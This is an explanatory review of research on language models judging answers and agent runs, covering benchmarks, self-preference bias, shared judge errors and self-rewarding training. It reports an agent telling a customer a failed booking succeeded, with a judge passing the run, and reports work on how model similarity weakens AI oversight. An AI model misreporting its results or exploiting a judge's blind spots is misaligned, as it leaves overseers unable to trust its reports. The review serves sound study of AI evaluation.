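The small trained model has the best average, but Gemini scores 12 points higher in mathematics. Both prompted models date from the first half of 2025, and their makers have released several generations since, so current frontier models may well judge better. However, Malik and colleagues tried two ways of prompting each model and reported the better result, which slightly inflates the prompted models' scores.

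More recent results suggest that a general-purpose model can match the trained reward model in the table. *Skill-RM* (2026) has a general-purpose model follow an evaluation procedure packaged as an "agent skill". With this method, Qwen3.5-27B, an open model from Alibaba, scored 85.0% on RewardBench 2, 91.5% on RM-Bench and 82.1% on JudgeBench, compared with 84.1%, 92.8% and 80.0% for the reward model.

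Models with strong reasoning judge mathematics and code well. OpenAI's o3-mini, a reasoning model from early 2025, judged 87.5% of the mathematics pairs and all 42 coding pairs on JudgeBench correctly. Tan and colleagues had four older models solve the questions as well as judge them, and found that overall judging accuracy was close to solving accuracy. GPT-4o solved 54.6% correctly and judged 56.6% correctly. The gap was larger within subjects, as GPT-4o judged mathematics better than it solved it (75% against 59%) but judged programming problems worse than it solved them (60% against 74%). A judge that recognises a right final answer may still fail to find the faulty step in a wrong one. Yang and colleagues treat these as separate abilities that need separate tests, which matters if training rewards individual steps.

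**Factual questions.** The same o3-mini scored only 67.5% on JudgeBench's knowledge questions, which fits the earlier finding that models can rarely check facts they haven't learned. Factuality scores on RewardBench 2 are higher, but its labels come from two language models that had to agree on whether an answer was accurate. This excludes cases where the models disagreed, which are probably harder than average. If both models share a false belief, the benchmark can also mark a judge's correct answer wrong, although the researchers checked some examples by hand.

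**Safety.** Safety scores near 90% or above on RewardBench 2 come from judging whether an answer should comply with a request or refuse it, and the benchmark avoids areas where users might reasonably disagree. Accuracy is much lower on the safety preferences in PKU-SafeRLHF. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports 58–67% for four existing generative reward models with 7 billion parameters, and 68% and 72% for two versions of its own method. The two benchmarks were run on different judges, but size can't explain the whole gap, since an 8-billion-parameter model scored 96.7% for safety on RewardBench 2. Recognising a refusal is probably easier than ranking two answers that both engage with a delicate question.

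**Open-ended chat** often has no correct answer to verify, so researchers either give some answers a clear defect or compare the judge with people. In RewardBench 2's focus domain, the defective answers respond to slightly altered versions of the prompt, so they miss the point of the original. A high score shows that a judge notices irrelevance, but it is weak evidence that the judge can choose well between relevant answers. Disagreement among people puts a low limit on how often a judge can agree with them, and the largest PaLM 2 judge in the RLAIF experiments had already reached that limit on summaries.

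Judges do worst on exact instructions, such as "Answer without the letter u". Claude Opus 4 picked the compliant answer only 41.9% of the time. An ordinary program can check such constraints, and Malik and colleagues used one to make the labels, so developers have little reason to rely on a language model for them.

*Magis-Bench* (2026) tests models in Portuguese on 74 questions from Brazilian examinations for judges. Four frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, graded the answers of 23 models using the official marking criteria. Their rankings were almost identical, with a Kendall's W of 0.984, where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings. But this only measures how well the four graders agree with each other, and they could share mistakes about Portuguese legal writing. Ranking 23 models of varying quality overall is also much easier than ranking two answers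 to one question.

### Agents that report success

Judging is harder when the model being judged has taken actions as well as written text. An agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task, such as changing a flight booking. The judge reads the agent's trajectory, which is the record of what it did, and decides whether the task succeeded. *OSReward* (2026) tests 27 models as judges of agents that operate computers. Its judges normally see the last five states of a run, along with the agent's reasoning and actions, and have no tools for checking anything.

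*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) studied how often judges pass runs that failed. One of its tests, τ-bench, simulates customer service and counts a run as successful if the final state of a database matches the correct one. The judge is given only the conversation and the tool results. The same frozen model, Qwen2.5-7B, ran the agents and judged them, so this is close to self-judgment.

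Of 62 test runs, 10 succeeded. With a generic hand-written rubric, the judge passed 11 runs, 9 of which had failed. Only 18% of the runs it passed were real successes, compared with 16% of all runs, so a pass was almost no evidence of success. In one run that the judge passed, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount did not add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had gone through.

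Quinn and colleagues then improved the rubric automatically. The judge marked runs with known outcomes, and a model rewrote the rubric in response to the mistakes, keeping versions that did at least as well on a separate set of runs. The final rubric listed evidence for the judge to look for, such as a verified order and tool calls without errors. It reduced false passes on the test runs from 9 to 6, which is a reduction of one third, although the paper describes it as over-crediting "about half as often". The judge still missed 8 of the 10 successes.

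Even that reduction could easily be chance, since the two rubrics led to different verdicts on only three runs (p = 0.25). On WebShop, a simulated online shop, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 out of 47. Overall accuracy on τ-bench rose from 73% to 77%, but a judge that marked every run as a failure would have scored 84%. Accuracy is therefore a poor summary when most runs fail. If the verdict is the reward, the important measure is how often a confident false report of success earns the same reward as an actual success.

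These results come from a small model, and larger ones may be much harder to fool. But they show why researchers need to check such judges against outcomes or human annotations. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) uses human annotations for agents that operate phones, and an earlier benchmark, AgentRewardBench, does the same for web agents.

### What makes a judge more accurate

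Larger reward models tend to judge more accurately, other things being equal. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) lists RM-Bench scores for Skywork-Reward-V2 models built on Qwen3. The scores rise from 74.4% with 0.6 billion parameters to 82.6% with 8 billion, and from 54.8% to 70.1% on the hard pairs. But the starting model and the training data can matter more than size. The 8-billion-parameter version built on Llama 3.1 scored 92.8%, and a version trained on 40 million preference pairs scored 96.0%. An older Skywork model with 27 billion parameters scored 67.6%, lower than the V2 model with 0.6 billion. Malik and colleagues found that in mathematics, reward models built on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 beat those built on Llama models ten times the size.

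**Prompt wording** also affects accuracy. On JudgeBench, GPT-4o scored 50.9% when asked only to name the better answer, and 56.6% when told to write its own answer first and then analyse both candidates. But longer prompts aren't always better. When Quinn and colleagues added four labelled examples to the generic rubric, false passes on τ-bench rose from 9 to 17, apparently because the examples made the judge more likely to pass fluent runs.

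**Reasoning before the verdict** brings the largest gains, though not on every task. The JudgeBench score of o3-mini rose from 70.6% at its low reasoning setting to 80.9% at its high one. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) shows where reasoning helps, by comparing a fast mode that scores answers immediately with a slow mode that reasons first. For its judge built on Qwen3-8B, the JudgeBench results were:

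| Subject | Fast | Slow |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 62.6% | 61.9% |
| Logical reasoning | 58.6% | 77.6% |
| Mathematics | 78.4% | 82.1% |
| Coding | 67.9% | 81.0% |

Reasoning lets the judge work through a puzzle or a program, but it can't supply a missing fact. Reasoning lowered the smaller Qwen3-4B's accuracy on knowledge questions from 63.6% to 58.0%.

Sampling several verdicts and taking the majority can correct random errors, but not consistent ones. If a judge is right 70% of the time on every pair, and its verdicts are independent, a majority of three is right 78% of the time. If it is instead right 90% of the time on three quarters of the pairs and 10% of the time on the rest, its average is still 70%, but a majority of three is right only 73.6% of the time. No number of votes can raise that above 75%, because on the remaining quarter more votes make a wrong majority more likely.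 Voting also doesn't help if the judge always picks the most probable token, since it then gives the same verdict every time on the same input.

**Rubrics** can help or harm. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, trained two judges with 8 billion parameters on 5,000 preference pairs, then let the models each judge was built from write a rubric for each new pair. They tested the judges on RM-Bench's hard pairs, where a rubric might be expected to direct attention away from style. A randomly chosen rubric made little difference. Kawabata and Sugawara then had GPT-5 rate the rubrics and looked at 300 pairs for which the model had written at least one good and one poor rubric:

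| Judge built on | No rubric | Random rubric | Good rubric | Poor rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 50.3% | 48.3% | 58.5% | 39.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 61.0% | 62.4% | 74.7% | 49.3% |

A good rubric raised accuracy by 8.2 and 13.6 points, while a poor one made the judge clearly worse than having no rubric. So models can write useful rubrics for themselves, but not reliably. The gain from good rubrics is an optimistic estimate, because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the preferred answer from the rejected one. A developer who doesn't already know which answer is better can't pick rubrics that way.

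To address this, they trained the model to write better rubrics and to ignore bad ones. For each training pair, the model wrote 16 rubrics, and the researchers measured how far each moved its verdict towards or away from the labelled winner. They paired the most helpful rubrics with the most misleading ones and used these pairs to train the rubric writer with DPO. They also trained the judge to identify misleading rubrics. When it identified one, it judged the pair again without a rubric. This raised the Qwen3 judge's RM-Bench score from 81.3% to 87.8% and its JudgeBench score from 60.1% to 63.5%. The method needs preference labels but no human-written rubrics.

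Those labels do not always help, though. Qwen3-8B averaged 75.0% across four benchmarks before any reward training and 74.7% after training on the 5,000 pairs without rubrics. The same training raised the weaker Tulu model from 45.3% to 55.0%. A small set of outside labels may therefore add little to a model that already judges fairly well.

### Calibration and predicting another judge

Accuracy is how often a judge is right, while calibration is whether its confidence matches how often it is right. If a judge is calibrated, about 70% of the verdicts to which it gives a 70% probability are correct. A judge that is right 90% of the time but gives every verdict a 99.9% probability is accurate but badly calibrated. Even a calibrated judge's confidence may not show which verdicts to trust, for example if it is right 75% of the time and gives every verdict a 75% probability. Calibration matters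 when training uses the judge's probabilities as soft labels, because an overconfident error then affects training almost as much as a wrong hard label would.

A judge that ranks answers better may still give grades that are less well calibrated. On WebShop, where runs earn partial credit, the rubric that Quinn and colleagues developed ranked runs slightly better than the generic one did. Its rank correlation with the true scores was 0.41, compared with 0.37 for the generic rubric. But its grades were further from the true scores, by about 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1.

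The ties domain in RewardBench 2 tests whether differences in score reflect differences in quality. A prompt such as "Name a color of the rainbow" has seven equally correct answers. Suppose a judge gives "red" 9, "green" 5 and "brown" 4. It ranks both correct answers above the wrong one, but the gap between the correct answers is four times the gap between "green" and "brown". Training on these scores would teach the policy to say "red" much more strongly than to avoid "brown".

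Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evaluation Is Already There*, use "calibration" for something else: how closely a model predicts the scores that another judge will give its answers. They used Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model with only pretraining, and showed it a few examples of the format. It answered open-ended prompts and predicted the scores, from 0 to 9, that GPT-5.4 would assign for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their measure is

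calibration = (1 − average error / 9)²

A perfect prediction scores 1. Across three benchmarks, the base model scored between 0.50 (missing by roughly 2.6 points) and 0.70 (missing by roughly 1.5). Zhang and colleagues conclude that models acquire much of this ability in pretraining and that later training mainly brings it out. In support of this, training on 160 examples raised the score on another dataset from 0.63 to 0.73.

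The measure doesn't show whether the model can distinguish its good answers from its bad ones. Suppose GPT-5.4 gives half the answers a 6 and half an 8 on every attribute. A model that always predicts 7 is off by one point and scores 0.79, but it can't rank the answers. Zhang and colleagues designed their training to discourage such middling predictions. They found that the untrained model did worst when GPT-5.4's scores were very high or very low, while the trained model predicted well across the whole range. This is better evidence that the trained model distinguishes between answers.

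A model can predict a judge accurately and still be wrong. If GPT-5.4 overrates confident answers, a model that predicts it perfectly will overrate them too. Suppose a judge agrees with people on 80% of pairs, and a model predicts the judge's choice 90% of the time, with errors unrelated to the judge's. The model then agrees with people 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). GPT-5.4 also supplied the training scores and served as the main evaluator, which Yang and colleagues call a circular test. To address this, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite score the answers as well, and the trained model still predicted best. That shows the ability is not specific to one judge, but, as the researchers acknowledge, no human rated the answers, and they ran each training condition only once.

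### From benchmark pairs to training pairs

Benchmark accuracy is limited evidence for self-judgment, mainly because training requires a different comparison. A policy that learns from its own judgments has to rank several of its own answers to the same prompt, which are often similar in style and quality. RewardBench 2 uses answers from 20 models, some of which were told to make subtle factual errors. RM-Bench mostly takes both answers from one model, but its general-knowledge errors were inserted deliberately. Judges may spot errors like these more easily than ones they would make themselves.

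JudgeBench comes closer, because its wrong answers are GPT-4o's natural mistakes on questions it sometimes gets right. Tan and colleagues also made a second set of 270 pairs, using answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet:

| Judge | GPT-4o's answers | Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Claude was almost 20 points less accurate when judging its own answers. Part of the drop came from Claude's answers being harder to judge, since GPT-4o also did slightly worse on them. If the judge's ability, the difficulty of the pairs and the penalty for judging one's own answers simply add up, the penalty averages about 8 points across the two models. Some penalty is expected because the benchmark includes only questions that the model writing the answers sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, but those are also the only questions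 where selection can help.

Contradictory verdicts count as errors, so the 44.8% doesn't mean that Claude would have done better by choosing at random. If, say, another 30% of its verdicts had changed with the order, averaging the two orders and breaking ties at random would have picked the right answer 60% of the time. These are 2024 models, and newer ones score far higher on the original pairs, but their own mistakes are also likely to be harder to detect.

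A judge that does well on a benchmark may not train a good policy. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to pick the best of 16 answers from a fixed model, and RewardBench 2 scores predicted the quality of the chosen answers well (a correlation of 0.87). When they used 17 reward models in reinforcement learning, those with very low benchmark scores tended to train worse policies, but those scoring from 49.8% to 68.5% trained similarly good ones. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already found that, among the top models, higher scores on the original RewardBench went with worse results after training.

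*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a similar reversal. The trained Skywork model from the table above scored higher on RewardBench 2 than the prompted judges, but in early experiments, labeling preference data with its scores produced significantly worse models. The project used a large prompted Qwen 3 model as the judge instead.

One cause of such failures may be a mismatch between the reward model and the policy. When Malik and colleagues trained the two from different versions of Llama 3.1, high-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy, even though both versions came from the same pretrained model. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from those used in reinforcement learning also hurt results. They recommend training one's own model with a successful reward model's recipe rather than downloading the highest scorer. A policy that judges itself avoids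 the first mismatch, which might compensate for some loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't test that, because all its reward models had learned from separate preference data.

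## Do models favour their own answers and overlook their own errors?

The answers that Claude 3.5 Sonnet misjudged were all its own, so it can't have been favouring itself over a rival. Most research on models judging their own work instead has a judge compare its own answer with another model's. Judges often pick their own answer, and researchers disagree about why. The cause matters because only some of those proposed would also distort a choice between two answers from the same policy.

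### Measuring self-preference

Self-preference bias is the rate at which a judge picks its own answer minus the rate at which that answer is truly better. A judge that picks its own answer 80% of the time has no bias by this measure if that answer is better 80% of the time, and a bias of 10 percentage points if it is better only 70% of the time.

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split this figure into two kinds of mistake. Let q be the share of comparisons that the judge's answer deserves to win. Let u be the rate at which the judge picks its own answer when it is worse, and m the rate at which it picks its own answer when it is better. Then

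bias = (1 − q) × u − q × (1 − m)

The first term is the undeserved credit the judge gives its own answers, and the second is the deserved credit it withholds from them. In the example, q is 0.7. If m is 0.95 and u is 0.45, the undeserved credit is 13.5 points and the withheld credit is 3.5 points. The difference is the 10-point bias.

This figure can mislead when the judge is poor. Suppose a weak model should win 30% of its comparisons with a stronger one, but picks each winner at random. It picks its own answer half the time, so its bias is 20 points, although authorship played no part in its choices. A strong model that should win 70% of the time and also picked at random would have a bias of −20 points. Much of the dispute about self-preference is over how many of the published figures result from poor judging in this way.

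### Do models prefer writing that they recognise?

The best-known explanation for self-preference is that models recognise their own writing. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) tested this using summaries that GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Llama 2 7B and people had written of 2,000 news articles. In one task, each model picked the better of two summaries, one of which was its own. In a separate task, it picked the one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time.

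The researchers had no human ratings of these summaries, so they relied on whether the models' judgments were consistent with each other. When two models judge the same pairs of their summaries, the probabilities they give to their own should add up to 1. The sums were greater than 1, so the models could not all have been right. But if a good judge correctly gives itself 0.7 and a weak judge guesses at random, giving itself 0.5, the sum is 1.2 even though neither favours itself. This may partly explain the result, because Llama 2 reversed its verdict 89% of the time when the summaries swapped places, and GPT-3.5 did so 58% of the time.

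Stronger evidence came from changing how well the models recognised their own writing. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 identified their own summaries more than 90% of the time. Across many fine-tuned versions, the better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. The judges slightly preferred summaries written before the fine-tuning, so better summaries don't explain the result. Panickssery and colleagues accept that the correlation doesn't prove that recognition causes preference. Fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their choices overall, which could have affected both measures.

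### How much of the preference is deserved?

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with known answers to check whether models were right when they preferred their own answers. Eleven open models compared their answers to mathematics, general knowledge and programming questions with those of seven other models. Where only one of the two answers was right and the largest models chose their own, that choice was usually correct. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer in mathematics, it was correct 97% of the time.

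When its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, however, Qwen2.5-72B still picked its own 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% of the time on general knowledge. Weaker models tended to do so less often. The two results are compatible. Suppose a judge has the better answer in 90 of 100 comparisons and picks itself in all 90, but also picks itself in 8 of the other 10. About 92% of its votes for itself are correct, yet it picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where the other answer is better. A strong model gets few questions wrong that weaker models get right, and its reasoning is presumably most misleading on those questions.

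Open-ended requests have no answer key, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the combined verdict of three other models as the standard. It measures bias as the win rate a judge gives itself minus the win rate the three models give it. This correction can change the conclusion. Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama 3.1 70B, while the three outside judges gave it 54.5%, so it had slightly underrated itself. A comparison with Llama's verdict alone, which gave Qwen only 50.0%, would have suggested favouritism.

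On this measure, bias shrank as models grew. Against the same Llama opponent, the Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters had a bias of 41.7 points, and the one with 14 billion had a bias of 2.1 points. Small differences mean little, though, because when people judged 100 pairs, they agreed with the three models on 74, and the human and model judgments gave win rates for the same model that differed by 3 points.

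A tiny model should rarely beat one with 70 billion parameters, so the figure of 41.7, which is close to what random guessing would produce, may also reflect poor judgment rather than self-preference. Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for this problem. They took cases where the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the rival's. If the judge chooses the substitute just as often as its own answer, it is bad at spotting inferior answers in general. Self-preference is measured only by how much more often it chooses its own.

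They re-ran four earlier studies with this control. The table shows their results for Qwen2.5 models on open-ended requests from *Beyond the Surface*. The middle column of percentages follows from the other two figures by subtraction.

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 points |
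| 3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 points |
| 7B | 37.6% | 32.7% | 4.9 points |
| 14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | 9.2 points |
| 32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model chose almost at random, regardless of who wrote the answer. The largest accepted far fewer bad answers, but it was about twice as likely to accept a bad answer if it had written the answer itself. The bigger models therefore made fewer mistakes in their own favour, but a larger share of those mistakes were ones they would not have made on other answers.

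Across 37,448 comparisons, the control accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that the earlier methods measured, and about half of the experiments no longer showed a statistically significant bias. The results varied widely, however. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B still accepted its own wrong answers 20 points more often than other models' wrong answers, although this comparison used only 20 questions. On the news summaries that Panickssery and colleagues had studied, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 accepted their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points *less* often than other models' inferior summaries. GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior.

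Reasoning before the verdict also looks less helpful under this control. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to back their own mistakes. Roytburg and colleagues found that it sometimes narrowed the difference between how judges treated their own wrong answers and how they treated other models', but sometimes widened it, particularly for Qwen models. These findings can both be true if reasoning helps judges reject wrong answers in general but doesn't make them treat their own the same as other models'.

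The 89.6% figure should give little reassurance to a developer who wants to train on self-judgment. The control removes every error that the judge would also have made about another model's answer, including errors that the two models share. That is appropriate for testing whether the judge favours itself, but rewarding a wrong answer does the same damage in training whether or not the judge would have accepted it from another model.

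### Comparing a judge with other judges

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, tried another kind of control. Annotators chose between the answers in 2,205 pairs, in seven languages, on criteria such as relevance, truthfulness and overall quality. The researchers measured how much more often a judge preferred answers from its own model family than the annotators did, then subtracted the corresponding excess for six control judges. If annotators prefer a model's answers 50% of the time, a judge from the same family 66% and the control judges 55%, the excesses are 16 and 5 points, so the self-preference is 11 points.

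In nine of the twelve pairings of a judge with a related writer, the judge favoured the writer's answers by between 5.2 and 11.0 points. The largest preference was for GPT-4's answers when GPT-5 was the judge. Only two models judged their own answers: GPT-4o-mini favoured its own by 10.0 points, while Llama 3.3 70B marked its own down by 3.2.

When the judges assess the same pairs, the human labels cancel out of these figures. In the example, 16 − 5 equals 66 − 55 because both excesses are measured from the annotators' 50%. The figures therefore measure how far a judge departs from other judges, not from people.

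Some of the apparent self-preference may be a preference for length. All twelve judges were compared with people, and GPT-4o-mini exceeded people's preference for long answers by the most. It also wrote the longest answers in all six languages in which it judged its own work. In English, where GPT-4's answers were the shortest on average, GPT-4o-mini marked them down by 7.0 points. Length can't explain all of it, though, because Claude Sonnet 4 also favoured long answers more than people did, yet it preferred Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers by 7.6 points even though they were among the shortest.

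### Familiar wording or shared belief?

Mahbub and Feng (2026), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, changed the answers to find out what judges were responding to. Their models answered multiple-choice questions about long passages and explained their choices. Each judge then compared its own answer with another model's. DeepSeek-V3 overrated itself, giving its own answers a win rate of 73% when the true rate was 66%. The weaker models underrated themselves.

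In one experiment, researchers replaced two words in the judge's own answer with synonyms. Judges then recognised their own answers less often and favoured their own wrong answers less often. The same edits had a smaller effect on judges assessing other models' answers, and people rated the edited and original versions as equally good. This suggests that the edits reduced the bias by hiding who wrote the answers, not by making the answers worse.

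Next, they had the judge paraphrase the rival answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Self-preference rose, though it should have fallen further if style were the only cause. With the difference in style gone, the judge apparently chose the answer whose content it agreed with, which meant choosing the wrong answer when its own was wrong.

A third experiment tested wording against content by swapping the explanations attached to the judge's and the rival's options. The three stronger models became more likely to pick the rival's correct option when its explanation was in their own words. Wording therefore influenced their choices even when the content contradicted their original answer.

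Rewriting had a different effect in *Beyond the Surface*, where DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style, such as a humorous one. The bias of the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points, and that of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B fell from 8.4 to 5.9. The effect may have differed because open-ended answers contain fewer definite claims for a judge to agree or disagree with, so wording accounts for more of the preference. The shared style also belonged to neither model, whereas Mahbub and Feng had used the judge's own style.

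### Errors that judges share

If a judge fails because it makes the same mistakes as the model that wrote the answer, replacing it with a different model might not help, since the replacement may make them too. *PRIMEAPE* gives some idea of how often models share errors.

Mikhailov and colleagues looked at the five judges that best predicted the annotators' choices. These judges were wrong on about 38% of comparisons. When one was wrong, another was also wrong 69% of the time, compared with the 38% expected if their errors were independent. All five gave the same wrong verdict on 8.9% of comparisons, compared with an expected 0.8%. A majority vote of the five did slightly worse than the best single judge.

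Judges from the same family agreed with each other barely more than judges from different families, so coming from different developers is weak evidence that two judges are independent. But some of these shared errors may be the annotators' mistakes. Only one person labelled each pair before a reviewer checked it, and in 57% of the unanimous errors the judges preferred one answer where the annotator saw a tie.

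*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) makes the broader claim in its title that similarity between models weakens their supervision of one another. Its experiments included using a 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to judge 38 other models.

Combining several judges' ratings can correct errors peculiar to one model, but not errors the models share. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *UDA* that judges rated their own answers anywhere from 38% lower to 90% higher than other judges rated the same answers. Adjusting each judge's ratings towards the consensus raised the average correlation with human rankings from 0.65 to 0.81. But the researchers acknowledge that if most judges favour wordy answers, the consensus will too.

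Training can also make models more alike. *Preference Leakage* (2025) studied judges assessing "student" models trained on data written by the judge or a related model. Each judge favoured its own students, especially small ones. The bias was hardest to detect on subjective questions, which have no answer key to check against.

### What matters when the policy writes every answer

In self-judgment, the policy usually writes both answers in a pair, so a general preference for its own work should largely cancel out. Suppose answer A scores 0.5 higher than answer B on the Bradley-Terry scale, and the judge adds 2 to the score of anything the policy wrote. Both scores rise by 2, so the gap stays at 0.5 and the judge still prefers A with 62% probability. Subtracting the group's average score, as GRPO does, also removes the bonus.

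A bias toward familiar phrasing doesn't cancel, because some of the policy's answers are more typical of it than others. If B is worded the way the policy usually writes, and the judge adds 0.8 to B alone for that, the gap falls from 0.5 to −0.3 and the probability of choosing A falls to 43%. Training would then reinforce B, the worse answer.

Errors that the judge shares with the policy don't cancel out either. Suppose a policy answers a question correctly 30% of the time and otherwise repeats the same mistake. When shown one correct and one incorrect answer, the judge picks the policy's more common answer 80% of the time. Letting the judge choose between two of the policy's answers then lowers accuracy from 30% to 17.4%. On a question that the policy gets right 70% of the time, the same preference raises accuracy to 82.6%. The judge would therefore reinforce the policy's usual answer, whether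 or not it is right.

This argument is an inference from experiments that mostly compared different models. The closest evidence comes from two of them, neither of which trained a policy on the judge's verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's low accuracy on pairs of its own answers shows that a judge can struggle even without another model's answer to mark down, although those pairs were also somewhat harder. In Mahbub and Feng's paraphrasing experiment, both answers were in the judge's words, as they would be in a training pair, but another model had supplied the content of the competing answer.

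A more direct test would take right and wrong answers from a single policy and have an unrelated model rewrite both in one neutral style. If the policy then judged them more accurately, familiar wording had caused some of its errors. If it kept choosing the same wrong answers, the more likely cause would be that it makes the same mistakes when judging as when answering. Training one policy on judgments of the original pairs and another on judgments of the rewritten pairs would show how much the rewriting affects the trained policy.

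Self-preference matters again when the pool includes answers from other writers, such as people or a stronger model, because the judge then favours only some of the answers. It also affects measurements of how well training worked. If a judge related to the policy has a bias of 5 points in the policy's favour and gives it a 55% win rate against a rival, the two models are actually equally good.

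## Does a model improve when trained on its own judgments?

Across multiple studies, models trained on their own judgments, mostly of answers to open-ended requests, usually score higher than they did before this training. But the scores mostly come from another language model, so they could also rise because the answers got longer or closer to a style that the grader scores highly. The results are easier to trust when people graded the answers or researchers checked them against an answer key.

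### The founding experiment

Yuan and colleagues started with Meta's pretrained Llama 2 70B and taught it to answer requests and to grade answers, using Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations that people wrote and ranked. The model learned to answer requests by imitating 3,200 of the highest-ranked human answers. Open Assistant contains rankings but no written grades, so the researchers had an early version of the model grade the ranked answers out of five and briefly justify each grade. They kept only the judgments that put the answers in the same order as the human rankings, which left 1,630 training examples.

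Self-training then ran in rounds. A separate model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, supplied new prompts. The current model wrote four answers to each prompt and graded every answer three times, using the five-point prompt described earlier. The answer with the highest average grade became the winner of a preference pair, the one with the lowest became the loser, and the other two went unused. If the highest and lowest averages were equal, the researchers discarded the prompt. They then trained the model on the pairs with DPO, and the resulting model both wrote and graded the answers in the next round.

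Yuan and colleagues count the supervised model as iteration 1, so only two of their three iterations involve self-training, on 3,964 and 6,942 pairs.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2 wins | Agreement with human rankings | Mean answer length (characters) | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human answers only | – | 65.1% | – | 50.7% |
| Iteration 1: judging examples added | 9.94% | 78.7% | 1,092 | 60.3% |
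| Iteration 2: one round of self-training | 15.38% | 80.4% | 1,552 | 59.3% |
| Iteration 3: two rounds | 20.44% | 81.7% | 2,552 | 57.7% |

AlpacaEval 2 is a set of 805 prompts. GPT-4 compares the model's answer to each with one from GPT-4 Turbo. The final model won 20.44% of these comparisons, a higher win rate than Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 had on the leaderboard. GPT-4 also compared iterations 1 and 2 directly on 256 other prompts. Iteration 2 won 55.5% of those comparisons, lost 11.7% and tied the rest.

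### Better answers or longer ones?

The win rate doubled over the two rounds, but the average answer also became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have helped. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) gives some idea of how much GPT-4 rewards length. It reports a later experiment that repeated the last round of self-training with different settings of a rule that favours short answers. One version averaged 2,005 characters and won 35.4% of its comparisons, while another averaged 1,806 characters and won 32.0%. On AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if both answers were equally long, the two versions scored 35.5% and 35.8%. Making answers 10% shorter therefore lowered the raw win rate by over three points without lowering the length-controlled rate. Yuan and colleagues report only the raw rate, so length could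 explain a good part of their ten-point gain.

In a small human check, three of the researchers compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and later iterations beat the supervised baseline by larger margins. This makes it less likely that the gain came only from a bias in GPT-4's judgments, but length can also sway people, and the human judges had developed the method themselves.

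Scores did not improve on tests with an answer key, where style does not affect the score. Over the two rounds, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on school mathematics and from 35.5% to 31.9% on a set of factual questions. Scores on a broad test of academic knowledge stayed at about 69%. However, GPT-4's grades for mathematics answers on MT-Bench rose slightly, from 3.05 to 3.50 out of ten. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the gains in mathematics and reasoning were small because Open Assistant contains few prompts that require reasoning.

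The judge's improvement is also thin evidence that a model gets better at judging by training on its own verdicts. Its agreement with human rankings rose by 16.6 points, but 13.6 of those points came from training on supervised examples filtered using human rankings. The two rounds of self-training added only 3.0 points. The test set contained 541 answers, or roughly 500 pairs, so 3.0 points is about 15 pairs. In the last round, the share of the judge's top grades that went to the answer people had ranked first fell slightly, from 44.3% to 43.2%.

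Yuan and colleagues also tried leaving out the human-filtered judging examples. The resulting model gave nearly every response a 4, so most prompts ended in ties, leaving only 541 and 429 usable pairs in the two rounds. The model still improved on its supervised starting point, but it finished far behind the main version. The full method also used Anthropic's Claude 2 as another outside judge, comparing successive checkpoints to decide when to stop training.

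Training on the contrast between good and bad answers worked, but the researchers also tried a variant without the losing answers. They fine-tuned the model on 11,254 answers to which it had given full marks, and the result did no better than the baseline, with 29% wins and 30% losses.

### Why the gains fade

The need for contrast becomes harder to meet as training continues, because the policy's good and bad answers become more alike. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran ordinary self-rewarding for four rounds on Llama 3.1 8B. The model's length-controlled win rate rose from 8.7% to 13.3%, 17.0%, 17.5% and 19.9%. Meanwhile, the winning and losing answers in its training pairs became more similar in its internal representations. In separate grading by GPT-4o-mini, the score gap between winners and losers shrank to a ninth of its original size.

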